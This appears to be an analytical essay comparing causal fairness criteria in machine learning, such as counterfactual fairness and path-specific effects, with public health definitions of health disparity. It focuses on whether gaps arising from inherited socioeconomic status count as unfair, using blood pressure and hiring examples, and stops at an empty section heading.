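# Causal Fairness and Health Disparities: Whether Upstream Socioeconomic Pathways Count as Unfair

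## How a difference between social groups can arise

Researchers in fair prediction and public health use different definitions to judge differences between social groups. Fair prediction is the study of decisions based on statistical forecasts, such as whom to hire, lend money to or release before trial. Many researchers there call a decision unfair only if membership of a social group causes it. Public health researchers call a difference in health a disparity when it disadvantages a marginalised group and they judge it avoidable or unjust. They count it even when it comes from the group's poorer circumstances at birth, whether or not group membership caused those circumstances. Researchers in both fields object to a prejudiced employer or doctor, but they disagree about differences that come from what people inherit, such as their parents' income or the neighbourhood they grow up in.

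### A gap in blood pressure

In the United States, high blood pressure is more common among Black adults than White adults. Hardy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Blood Pressure Control among US Adults With Hypertension*, used a national survey that measures participants' blood pressure. After adjusting for age, they found hypertension in 46.9% of Black adults and 29.7% of White adults in 2021–2023, counting anyone who had a reading of at least 140/90 mm Hg or took medication for hypertension. Hardy, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease Events and Deaths Among Black Adults*, found that mean systolic pressure, the upper number of a reading, was 6.5 mm Hg higher in Black than in White adults aged 45 and over in 2015–2020. This gap causes deaths as well as illness, and they project that closing it would prevent more than 170,000 strokes, heart attacks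 and other cardiovascular events among Black adults over ten years.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, uses the example of a health system whose Black patients are more likely to still have uncontrolled blood pressure six months after a first visit. Clinicians who know little about a patient may fall back on stereotypes when they decide whether to step up treatment. Black patients also more often lack insurance, and so arrive with more chronic illness. Slavery, the Jim Crow segregation laws, and housing policy underlie both causes. Age narrows the gap, because blood pressure is harder to control in older people and the Black patients are typically younger, so a comparison that ignores age understates it.

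Hardly anyone would defend the stereotype or call older people's higher blood pressure an injustice. Childhood poverty is harder to classify as fair or unfair. No clinician at the first visit caused it, but it may well be part of why the blood pressure reading is high.

This kind of circumstance is usually called socioeconomic status, meaning a person's or family's position in terms of income, wealth, education and occupation. It is hard to measure. Most studies record one or two of these at a single moment, as Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, and Black families hold only a fraction of the wealth of White families with the same income. People whom a study treats as equal in status may therefore live in very different circumstances. The association with blood pressure is still reasonably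 clear. *Socioeconomic inequalities in blood pressure* reports that, in British cohort data, adult systolic pressure was 3.1 mm Hg higher for people from a disadvantaged childhood social class, and 5.0 mm Hg higher for those disadvantaged on a score that combines childhood class with the person's own education.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To say which sources of a gap count as unfair, both fields need a way to describe how the gap arises. Both usually use a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first variable would change the second. The arrows are assumptions, which a researcher bases on what is known about the setting. Someone who disputes a conclusion can often trace the disagreement to a single arrow.

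$R$ stands for social group (1 for the marginalised group, 0 for the privileged one), $H$ for historical processes, $S$ for socioeconomic status at birth, $D$ for a decision such as hiring, and $Y$ for an outcome such as blood pressure. $M$ stands for mediators, variables that group membership affects and that in turn affect the decision or outcome. $A$ stands for allowable covariates, which often include age. One accepts their unequal distribution between the groups as a fair source of difference.

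A college admissions example in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) has several mediators in a row. An applicant's race, $R$, affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect their preparation for college and their admissions test score. A chain like this, with every arrow pointing away from $R$ and towards the decision, is a directed path. If one could change $R$, the effect would pass through the mediators to the decision.

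Two variables can also be associated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose that, for historical reasons, one group lives disproportionately in poor neighbourhoods, and that living there raises blood pressure. Then $R$ and $Y$ are associated through the path $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S \rightarrow Y$, even if nobody treats anyone differently because of race. Statisticians call this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into $R$. Socioeconomic status at birth is then a confounder, since it affects the outcome and is associated with group membership through their shared cause. Income at forty may instead be a mediator if employers discriminate, so socioeconomic status can be either a confounder or a mediator depending on when it is measured.

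Racial categories and the meanings attached to them are social products that vary across time and place, as Nuru-Jeter and colleagues stress. This is why the arrow can run from history to race, even though laws do not alter anyone's ancestry. The historical process that produced these categories also distributed land, schooling and housing according to them.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. Jackson imagines an intervention in which a random draw from the decisions clinicians make for White patients of the same age, sex, diabetes status and baseline blood pressure determines whether a Black patient's treatment is intensified. One can then ask how much of the gap in blood pressure control would remain.

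A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person had something been different. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on educational testing, gives the example of how a test-taker of high socioeconomic status would have performed had they belonged to the low-status group. Nobody can observe the answer, because the test-taker belonged to only one of the two groups. Causal fairness criteria apply the same kind of question to decisions, such as whether an applicant would have got the job had their group membership been different.

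Researchers disagree about whether that question has a definite meaning when the group is a race. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) describe two positions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl allows counterfactuals such as "if they had been white" without specifying how the change would come about. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins first want a well-defined intervention, such as changing the name on a résumé. In a health version, mentioned in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, researchers show clinicians fictitious patients whose race is assigned at random. These experiments are clean, but they capture only how an employer or clinician reacts to perceived race, and leave out any effects race had on the person earlier in life.

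VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, avoid this problem with an approach that much of the health literature has since used. Under certain conditions, they interpret the racial difference that remains after adjusting for early-life socioeconomic status as the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of that status. The hypothetical intervention changes $S$ but not $R$, so, as they explain in their *Rejoinder* (2014), the difference can be interpreted causally without imagining a change in race itself.

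### Three kinds of path to a hiring decision

Mitchell and colleagues draw a graph of hiring that they call a "cartoon version of the world". A complex historical process shapes both a person's race and their socioeconomic status at birth ($H \rightarrow R$ and $H \rightarrow S$). Race and status each affect the hiring decision, partly straight and partly through education, which is the mediator $M$. That gives three kinds of path between race and the decision:

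- The direct path is $R \rightarrow D$. An employer turns down an applicant because the applicant is Black.
- The indirect path is $R \rightarrow M \rightarrow D$. A school steers Black pupils into less rigorous courses because of their race, and years later an employer hires on education.
- The back-door paths are $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S \rightarrow D$ and $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S \rightarrow M \rightarrow D$. Segregation left many Black families poor and in districts with worse schools. Their children get a worse education, as any child there would, and the employer again hires on education.

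The course-tracking and school-district examples come from *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017), which uses nearly the same graph. Education is on both an indirect path and a back-door path. An employer looking at two weak school records cannot tell that one applicant's teachers held them back because of race while the other applicant grew up poor.

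Mitchell and colleagues observe that the causal fairness criteria in their catalogue consider only directed paths, which here means the direct path and the indirect path. Back-door paths are not effects of race, so these criteria permit differences that arise through them. Public health researchers, by contrast, define health disparities to include those differences, such as the ones that arise through socioeconomic status at birth.

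The word "disparity" does not reliably show which view an author holds. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) uses it only for a causal effect, and requires a directed path with at least one biased link. Under this definition, if gender affects researchers' productivity and productivity affects who gets a faculty post, there can be a gender disparity in posts even though no committee looks at gender. A gap that arises entirely through a back-door path would not count as a disparity.

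A small invented example shows how much can hang on this. Suppose 60% of the marginalised group and 20% of the privileged group start life in poor families. Race has no effect on anyone's schooling, and the employer never considers it. The employer hires on education, and as a result takes 30% of applicants from poor families and 70% of the others, whatever their race. The hiring rate is then

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

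in the marginalised group and

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.62$$

in the privileged group. Switch any applicant's race while leaving their family's circumstances as they were, and the decision stays the same. The employer passes a causal fairness criterion with nothing to correct, and the whole inherited gap of 16 percentage points is still there. Someone who applied the public health definition to these hiring rates would count all 16 points, unless they had decided that family poverty was an acceptable ground for difference.

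Real gaps between groups combine several causes. Jackson and VanderWeele re-analysed a long-running American survey of Black and White men, then in their early forties, and found a gap in the logarithm of hourly wages of −0.41, meaning Black men's typical wage was about a third lower. Among men with the same childhood socioeconomic status, the gap was −0.30. Giving Black men the same distribution of school-age test scores as White men from similar homes would shrink that −0.30 to −0.11, if the study's assumptions about confounding hold. But this intervention would not change the difference in childhood status between the two groups, so the 0.11 of the original gap that childhood status accounts for would remain. Adding it back, as the linear models allow, leaves an overall gap of about −0.22, more than half the original.

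### Whether a gap exists, what caused it and whether it is unjust

Arguments about group differences often run these questions together, and the blood pressure figures show why it helps to keep them apart.

A gap between groups can be measured without a causal graph, but whether one appears can depend on what is measured. Using a threshold of 130/80 mm Hg, Fryar and Kit (2024) reported in *QuickStats*, a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that 58.0% of Black adults had hypertension, compared with 44.5% of all adults. Blood pressure control is the share of people with hypertension whose pressure is below a higher threshold, 140/90. Hardy and colleagues found control in 37.4% of Black and 52.2% of White adults with hypertension in 2017–2020. By 2021–2023 the figures were 49.6% and 51.8%, and the difference was no longer detectable. That may be real progress, but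 only about a quarter of the people sampled took part in the examination, and the survey had stopped oversampling minority groups, so the estimate for Black adults is imprecise (42% to 57%). Black adults were still far more likely to have hypertension.

None of these figures shows what causes the gap. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues warn that readers given only descriptive data may conclude that it is "simply the nature of things". In their 2025 paper, Hardy and colleagues cite a cohort study in which modifiable social and behavioural factors explained most of the higher incidence of hypertension among Black adults, and a trial in which intensive medication brought Black and White participants to similar blood pressures. The trial is good evidence that treatment can close the gap, but much weaker evidence that poor treatment caused it, and *Blood Pressure Control Among Non-Hispanic Black Adults*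 found lower control in 2013–2018 despite similar use of medication. *Historical Differences in School Term Length and Measured Blood Pressure* examines whether old schooling policies help explain a racial gap that persists among people with the same educational attainment.

Neither the size nor the cause of the gap determines whether it is unjust. For example, a patient may already have diabetes at a first visit. One could argue that the clinic had no control over the diabetes and should not be held responsible for it. One could also argue that medicine knows how to treat hypertension in diabetics, so failing to treat it equally well for everyone is unjust, whoever caused the diabetes. Jackson accepts either position, depending on the purpose of the comparison, and treats the choice as a value judgement that the researcher should state.

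The terms used in each field tend to build in a judgement about whether a gap is unfair. Calling a gap an inequity already implies that it is unjust and preventable. The causal fairness criteria also settle part of the question in advance. They let an analyst declare a directed path acceptable, such as the one through education, and leave it out of the test, but they provide no matching way to declare a back-door path unacceptable.

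## Counterfactual fairness and related causal criteria

The most influential causal fairness criterion is counterfactual fairness. Under this criterion, a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for machine-learning predictions about individuals, such as how many accidents a driver will have or how well an applicant will do at law school. Other researchers have proposed criteria that forbid less, usually because they think some effects of group membership are acceptable.

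### The definition and its three steps

Let $X$ stand for a person's recorded attributes other than their group, and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction of their outcome $Y$. $U$ stands for background variables, which are unobserved factors that nothing else in the model causes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attributes $x$ in group $r$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{R \leftarrow r}(U) = y \mid X = x, R = r) = P(\hat{Y}_{R \leftarrow r'}(U) = y \mid X = x, R = r)$$

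for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $r'$. The subscript $R \leftarrow r'$ means that an intervention has set group membership to $r'$. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. The left-hand side describes the prediction for this person as they are, and the right-hand side describes the prediction had their group been different. The definition uses probabilities because one can rarely work out a person's background variables exactly.

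Calculating the right-hand side takes more than a causal graph. It also takes a structural equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes. Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive driving, $U$, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a score for liking red cars is $X = 2R + U$ and the expected cost of accidents is $Y = 3U$. A driver in group $R = 1$ has a score of 5. The counterfactual prediction then takes three steps:

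1. Infer the person's background variables from the facts about them (abduction). Here $U = 5 - 2 = 3$.
2. Change group membership and leave the background variables alone (action). $R$ becomes 0 and $U$ stays at 3.
3. Recompute whatever depends on group membership, ending with the prediction itself (prediction). The driver's score would have been 3.

An insurer that sets its price in proportion to $X$ fails the test, because the driver pays for a score of 5 but would have paid for a score of 3 if their race were different. An insurer that charges $3(X - 2R)$ sets a price of 9 in both cases. The fair formula has to include race to cancel its influence on the choice of car. Leaving race out of the inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, would charge one group more for a taste unrelated to accidents.

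The first step is much harder with real data. Kusner and colleagues used the method to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, affects both sets of grades and the test scores, that race and sex also affect all three, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable, including race and sex. The loss of accuracy was small, but the fairness of the result depends on the assumed model. Kusner and colleagues say that no data, even from experiments, can fully confirm such a model, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations.

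### Variables that group membership does not affect

A variable is a descendant of $R$ if a directed path leads from $R$ to it. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor built only from non-descendants of $R$ is counterfactually fair. In the proof, changing $R$ in the second step can alter only its descendants, so non-descendants keep their values in the third step, and so does any prediction calculated only from them. A predictor that uses descendants can also be counterfactually fair. The insurer's fair formula uses $X$, which is a descendant, and cancels the part that comes from race.

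In the hiring graph of Mitchell and colleagues, socioeconomic status at birth ($S$) is a non-descendant of race ($R$), because no arrow runs from $R$ to $S$. A counterfactually fair predictor may therefore use $S$. Suppose a lender refuses everyone born into a poor family and approves everyone else. If 60% of the marginalised group and 20% of the privileged group are born poor, as in the earlier hiring example, the lender approves 40% of the marginalised group and 80% of the privileged group. The rule is counterfactually fair because it depends on $S$ alone, even though the approval rates differ by 40 percentage points.

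Whether that seems right depends a good deal on how one imagines a person's race changing. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which world is the one where Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, is White. Bob might have been born to White parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to White parents, and either change could have given him a different neighbourhood and family income. They leave the question open. The hiring graph has no arrow from $R$ to $S$, which amounts to assuming that the White Bob grows up in exactly the same poverty.

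Kusner and colleagues noticed something close to this problem. Their definition allows a predictor to use a cause of a protected attribute if that cause is not itself protected. They say that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should blame the list of protected attributes rather than the definition, and that one should typically expect the list to include the causes of whatever is on it. For example, if race is protected and mother's race is a cause of race, mother's race should be protected too. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, read this as an explicit requirement. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that it never was one. He takes responsibility for the confusing paragraph and says that the choice of protected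 attributes is a value judgement, which no automated procedure should make.

This choice has large consequences for inherited poverty. Suppose a mother's race affects both her child's race and, through how employers treat her, the family's income when the child is born. The lender's rule passes if only the child's race is protected, but it fails if the mother's race is also protected, because family income is then a descendant of a protected attribute. An analyst who objects to a back-door path can therefore bring it within the criterion by protecting the variable where the path starts. This is easier when that variable is the mother's race than when it is a century of housing policy, because housing policy is not an attribute of the applicant.

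The issue does not arise in the original examples, because race has no causes in any of them. In the insurance graph, arrows run from race and aggressive driving to the red car, and no arrow points to race. In another example, a city predicts arrests to allocate police. Because of historically segregated housing, race affects where people live, and heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests. $U$ stands for "the totality of socioeconomic factors and policing practices" that influence both where someone lives and how likely they are to be arrested. No arrow connects $U$ with race, so the model treats these socioeconomic factors as statistically independent of race. Kusner and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they expect demographic attributes to share no causes with the outcome.

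A graph in which nothing causes race contains no back-door path from race to the outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of fairness definitions, points out that the effect of group membership along all causal paths then equals the raw difference between the groups. Any part of the difference that came from inherited poverty would count as an effect of race, and a counterfactually fair predictor would have to remove it. The law school model has the same property. Parental income may well affect test scores, but any part of its influence that is associated with race is included in the arrow from race to the score. How strictly the criterion treats inherited disadvantage therefore depends on the graph, and researchers disagree about where socioeconomic status belongs in it.

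### Criteria that forbid less

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three versions of the counterfactual test. In the context of hiring, let $d_i(r)$ be the decision that person $i$ would get if their group were $r$, and let $D(r)$ be the same quantity for a person drawn at random. The strongest version, individual counterfactual fairness, requires

$$d_i(1) = d_i(0) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

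Conditional counterfactual fairness requires equality only on average among people with the same recorded data:

$$E[D(1) \mid \text{data}] = E[D(0) \mid \text{data}].$$

For a yes-or-no decision this is essentially the definition of Kusner and colleagues, which also conditions on a person's recorded attributes. Counterfactual parity is weaker still and requires equality only on average over the whole population:

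$$E[D(1)] = E[D(0)].$$

These versions all concern the total effect of group membership, which includes the direct path and the paths through mediators such as education. The analyst chooses the protected attribute and draws the graph, but does not have to judge whether each path is fair. The weaker versions do not protect individuals. Suppose an employer would hire 20 of 100 applicants only if they were White and another 20 only if they were Black. Changing everyone's race from White to Black leaves the number hired unchanged, so counterfactual parity holds, even though race determines whether 40 people are hired. Kusner and colleagues reject average criteria for this reason.

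Other criteria allow some directed paths. The narrowest is no direct effect, which forbids only the path $R \rightarrow D$. Let $m_i(r)$ be the education person $i$ would have had in group $r$. The criterion requires

$$d_i(r) = d_i(r', m_i(r)) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

On the right, the employer responds to the applicant as a member of the other group, but the applicant keeps the education they would have had in group $r$. This is close to what American courts look for in employment cases. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a federal appeals court that said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Experiments that swap the names on identical résumés test for this too. The criterion accepts every mediator as fair, so nobody has to sort them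 into fair and unfair. An employer who hires based on education therefore passes even if a school steered Black pupils out of rigorous courses because of their race.

Checking the criterion for each person requires knowing how the decision rule works, since each applicant has had only one education. With enough data on common causes, one can instead check whether the criterion holds on average, that is, whether $E[D(r)] = E[D(r', M(r))]$.

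Nabi and Shpitser think discrimination should cover whichever paths are objectionable in the setting. Their example is a physical fitness test that men pass more often than women. Using it to hire construction workers may be fair, while using it to hire accountants probably is not, although the path from gender through the test to the job is the same. Which paths count as discriminatory is, they say, a "domain specific issue". The resulting criterion, no unfair path-specific effects, requires that group membership have no average effect along the paths that someone has labelled unfair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) gives a compact formula. If $\rho$ is the set of unfair paths, the unfair effect is

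$$\Delta^{\rho} = E[D(1, 0; \rho) - D(0)],$$

where $D(1, 0; \rho)$ is the decision when group membership is 1 along the unfair paths and 0 along all others. The criterion requires $\Delta^{\rho} = 0$.

Suppose, for example, that the school's steering reduces the share of pupils who take rigorous courses from 70% to 50%. An employer who ignores race hires 70% of applicants who took them and 30% of those who did not. If the unfair path is $R \rightarrow M \rightarrow D$, the two averages are

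$$E[D(1,0;\rho)] = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.50$$

$$E[D(0)] = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

and the unfair effect is −8 percentage points. Someone who thinks an employer may always hire on education would leave the path out of $\rho$ and find nothing wrong.

Nabi and Shpitser also propose a remedy, which is to find the distribution closest to the observed one in which the unfair effect lies within limits the user sets, typically zero, and to make predictions from this "fair world". To do so they average over the variables on unfair paths, which discards information about the individual. Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, applies the idea to individuals. A decision is fair if it matches the one the person would have received had their group been different along the unfair paths only. Chiappa's method tries to remove only the unfair influence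 from the variables on those paths and keep the rest. If every directed path is unfair, the path-specific test becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* notes.

Researchers often use graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s to illustrate how causal paths are labelled fair or unfair. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but a slightly higher one after adjusting for department, because they applied to more competitive departments. In an appendix on path-specific fairness, Kusner and colleagues judge the path through department acceptable if it reflects a choice under the applicant's control. They say this treats free will as overriding any cultural conditions behind the choice. Someone who thinks girls are pushed away from certain subjects could use the same graph and data and label the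 path unfair.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues thought it tedious to judge every path and asked the analyst to judge variables instead. A resolving variable is one that group membership influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, as department choice might be at Berkeley. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from group membership to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Every directed path is suspect until someone justifies it, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint. They point out that if the analyst accepts no resolving variables, the criterion forbids all directed paths, but the prediction can still be statistically associated with group membership.

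From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, a variable such as a name that stands in for group membership. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy $Z$ makes no difference to the prediction:

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(Z = z)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(Z = z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $do(Z = z)$ means that someone sets the proxy to $z$. This is easier to interpret than an intervention on race, since one really can change the name on a form. It also catches much less.

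### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

Demographic parity is a much simpler criterion that needs no causal model. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, which for a yes-or-no prediction means

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid R = 1) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid R = 0).$$

The lender who refuses people born poor violates it by 40 percentage points. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) nonetheless argue, in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, that the two criteria are nearly the same.

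One half of their argument is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor, as they describe it, relies on background variables that are independent of group membership, so the distribution of predictions is the same in every group. This argument is valid if the background variables are in fact independent of group membership. They assume so because nothing points into the protected attribute in any causal model they know of. They add that background variables hold what is within a person's control and would be fair to use. Socioeconomic status at birth does not fit this description, because it is outside anyone's control and, in the hiring graph, is associated with race without being a descendant of it.

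Rosenblatt and Witter also prove that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can easily be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They define the prediction itself as the background variable. Since the prediction has the same distribution in both groups, it meets their requirement, and a predictor that repeats it does not change when group membership changes.

Silva objects that giving a mathematical quantity the name of a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a test score that follows a bell curve in each group. The predictor is the number of standard deviations a person scores above their own group's average, so its distribution is the same in both groups and demographic parity holds. But someone one standard deviation above average might not have kept that relative position had they belonged to the other group. If the correlation between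 a person's scores in the two scenarios is 0.5, this person's prediction in the other group would have been 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.75, instead of exactly 1. Nobody can learn that correlation from data, because each person takes the test in only one group.

I think Silva is right about the usual meaning of the claim.

Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting where one starts with a predictor and can build any causal model around it. Their result holds in that setting, but it shows only that someone free to invent the causal model can make any predictor with demographic parity look counterfactually fair. Once the causal model is fixed, demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

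Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest graph, where the predictor uses only background variables that are independent of group membership. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley example, assuming no confounding. Silva points out that the implication can fail when the predictor also uses observed variables that group membership does not affect, such as socioeconomic status at birth in the hiring graph.

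Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if and only if no unblocked path, meaning one that carries statistical association, connects group membership with the part of a person's data that it does not affect. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no causal effects cancel exactly and that nothing confounds group membership with the other variables. They consider the second assumption reasonable because other variables in the model typically do not cause group membership. The unblocked paths in their examples therefore come from how people are selected into a dataset. In a test on partly simulated income data, their counterfactually fair predictor had almost no gap between groups when the bias came from measurement error, but gaps of 13 and 14 percentage points when it came from selection.

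The same reasoning applies to a shared cause. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) shows that a classifier can satisfy one of counterfactual and group fairness without the other when an unblocked path connects a non-descendant to the sensitive attribute. According to the paper, such paths are to be expected in images but not in ordinary records, where race and sex are genetic facts that nothing else in the data causes. That distinction is doubtful for race. If historical processes shape both racial categories and the distribution of wealth, ordinary records also contain an unblocked path, $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S$.

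The lender does satisfy a conditional form of parity, because it rejects everyone born poor and approves everyone else, regardless of group. Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to this conditional parity when holding a set of legitimate factors constant leaves no unblocked path, and *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a similar result for numerical predictions. In the hiring graph, the factor to hold constant is $S$. Counterfactual fairness therefore has the same practical effect as accepting family poverty as an allowable covariate, but without requiring anyone to argue that it is allowable.

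### Bias and disparity as causal effects

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that contains at least one unjustified link. One unjustified link therefore makes everything downstream of it unfair. Whether a link is justified is an ethical question that researchers cannot answer with data.

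The unjustified link can come later on the path from race to the outcome. In the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a company required a high-school diploma that the jobs did not need, and race affected who had one. In Traag and Waltman's terms, the company's hiring had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity. This criterion is broader than one that prohibits only direct effects of race, which the company's hiring would have passed. It still requires a directed path from race to the outcome.

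Inherited poverty can therefore be unjust in their framework without being a racial disparity. If it is unjustified that children from poor families get worse schooling, the link $S \rightarrow M$ is a socioeconomic bias that leads to a socioeconomic disparity in hiring. But if history alone connects race with poverty at birth, the part of the racial gap that arises this way is neither a racial bias nor a racial disparity. Poor White children and poor Black children have the same complaint under this description, which leaves out that one group contains many more poor children.

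Traag and Waltman say that a difference which is neither a bias nor a disparity probably calls for no intervention. They are mainly concerned with differences that appear only because of how researchers select cases. Their advice is sensible for those differences, since correcting an artefact can do harm. It is much less convincing for poverty passed down from segregation, where the difference in people's lives is real and only its causal route keeps it from counting as a bias or a disparity.

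### Reasons to consider only the effects of membership

Despite this exclusion, there are good reasons for a criterion that considers only the effects of group membership. The most practical is that other sources of association can hide discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser construct a case in which employers discriminate against people with criminal convictions but also prefer men. Nearly all the men have convictions and nearly all the women do not. The hiring rate is 6.0% for people with convictions and 5.2% for people without, so a simple comparison finds no discrimination against those with convictions. Assigning convictions at random would remove the back-door path through gender that hides the discrimination, and the rates would then be 3.5% and 12.5%.

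The example is a strong reason to measure the effect of membership separately. It does not establish that influences along back-door paths are always harmless, and here the influence is employers' preference for men.

Isolating the effect of group membership also fits a common understanding of discrimination as something one party does to another because of their group. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in death sentences was not enough to prove discrimination and asked for evidence that "racial considerations played a part". It is reasonable to ask an employer to stop considering race, and an employer who has done so can satisfy a causal criterion even if the applicants' earlier lives were unequal. But the law is not consistent on this point, since the company in *Griggs* lost over a requirement that did not mention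 race.

Causal criteria also require people to state their assumptions. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the observed data can generally determine whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination, because two different causal processes can produce identical data. Someone therefore has to specify which process is at work and which variables are acceptable. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this is an advantage, since an intuitive notion of fairness that conflicts with the actual causal relationships can lead to bad outcomes. A causal graph can at least show two people who disagree about Berkeley that their dispute is about the arrow from gender to department.

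People can disagree despite this kind of openness. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows that people with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same predictor under the same criterion. Someone will conclude that the lender discriminates if they model family poverty as an effect of race, but not if they model both as effects of history.

Silva defends counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that a predictor may use, rather than as a way to settle such cases. An institution can add other requirements when it turns predictions into decisions. For example, a college could predict each applicant's grades with a counterfactually fair model and then reserve a minimum number of places for students from poor families. On this view, the criterion allows the inherited gap but does not justify it, and whether to reduce the gap is a separate moral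 decision for the college.

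## How public health defines a disparity

A causal fairness criterion starts from a person's group membership and follows its effects. Public health researchers usually start by finding groups whose health is worse, then ask whether the difference was preventable and whether it is fair. Differences due to inherited poverty can therefore count as disparities, although researchers disagree about how much one has to show about the causes.

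### Avoidable and unfair differences

In 1990, the British public health researcher Margaret Whitehead wrote a definition for the World Health Organization (WHO) that many later ones build on. She used the term inequities for health differences that are "unnecessary and avoidable" and that people also consider "unfair and unjust" (quoted in Bowleg, 2023, *The white racial frame of public health discourses about racialized health differences*).

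Whitehead listed seven determinants of health differences. She would not normally call a difference an inequity if it came from natural biological variation, from risks that people freely choose (such as dangerous sports), or from one group adopting a healthy habit first, when other groups can soon catch up. She thought many people would see injustice in differences that come from unhealthy behaviour that people have little choice about, from bad living and working conditions, and from poor access to essential services. The seventh is the tendency of sick people to move down the social scale. Their illness may have been unavoidable, but she thought their low income was preventable and unjust.

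Inherited poverty affects health through the three determinants that Whitehead expected many people to find unjust, though it is not a separate item on her list. A child born into a poor family may grow up in damp housing, far from a doctor, with parents who cannot afford good food. Whitehead's test gives the same result whether or not the child's race caused the family's poverty.

Whitehead and Dahlgren went further in *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health*, a 2006 paper for the WHO's European office, describing social inequities in health as systematic, socially produced and unfair. They argued that essentially all systematic health differences between socioeconomic groups in Europe are inequities, so there is no need to work out which are fair. In their view, these differences have no biological reason, and social structure largely shapes even the differences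 in lifestyle. They gave the example of Glasgow, where a baby born in the most disadvantaged neighbourhood could expect to live ten fewer years than one born in the most affluent.

This is probably too sweeping. If illness pushes people into poverty, some of the health difference between rich and poor comes from the illness itself. Whitehead had earlier accepted that this part might be unavoidable. This problem matters less for conditions at birth, because a newborn's later illness cannot have caused its parents' poverty.

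The WHO's later Commission on Social Determinants of Health similarly held that avoidable health differences are unjust whether the groups differ by income, occupation, education, ethnicity or sex, according to *Health equity and development* (Marmot, 2010). *Health Disparities and Cancer* (O'Keefe, Meltzer and Bethea, 2015) quotes WHO wording under which health inequities "arise from inequalities within and between societies". This requires the cause to be social inequality rather than group membership. A health difference that arises because segregation leaves many Black families poor meets this condition even if the only connection between race and poverty at birth is a back-door path.

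### Definitions that leave the cause open

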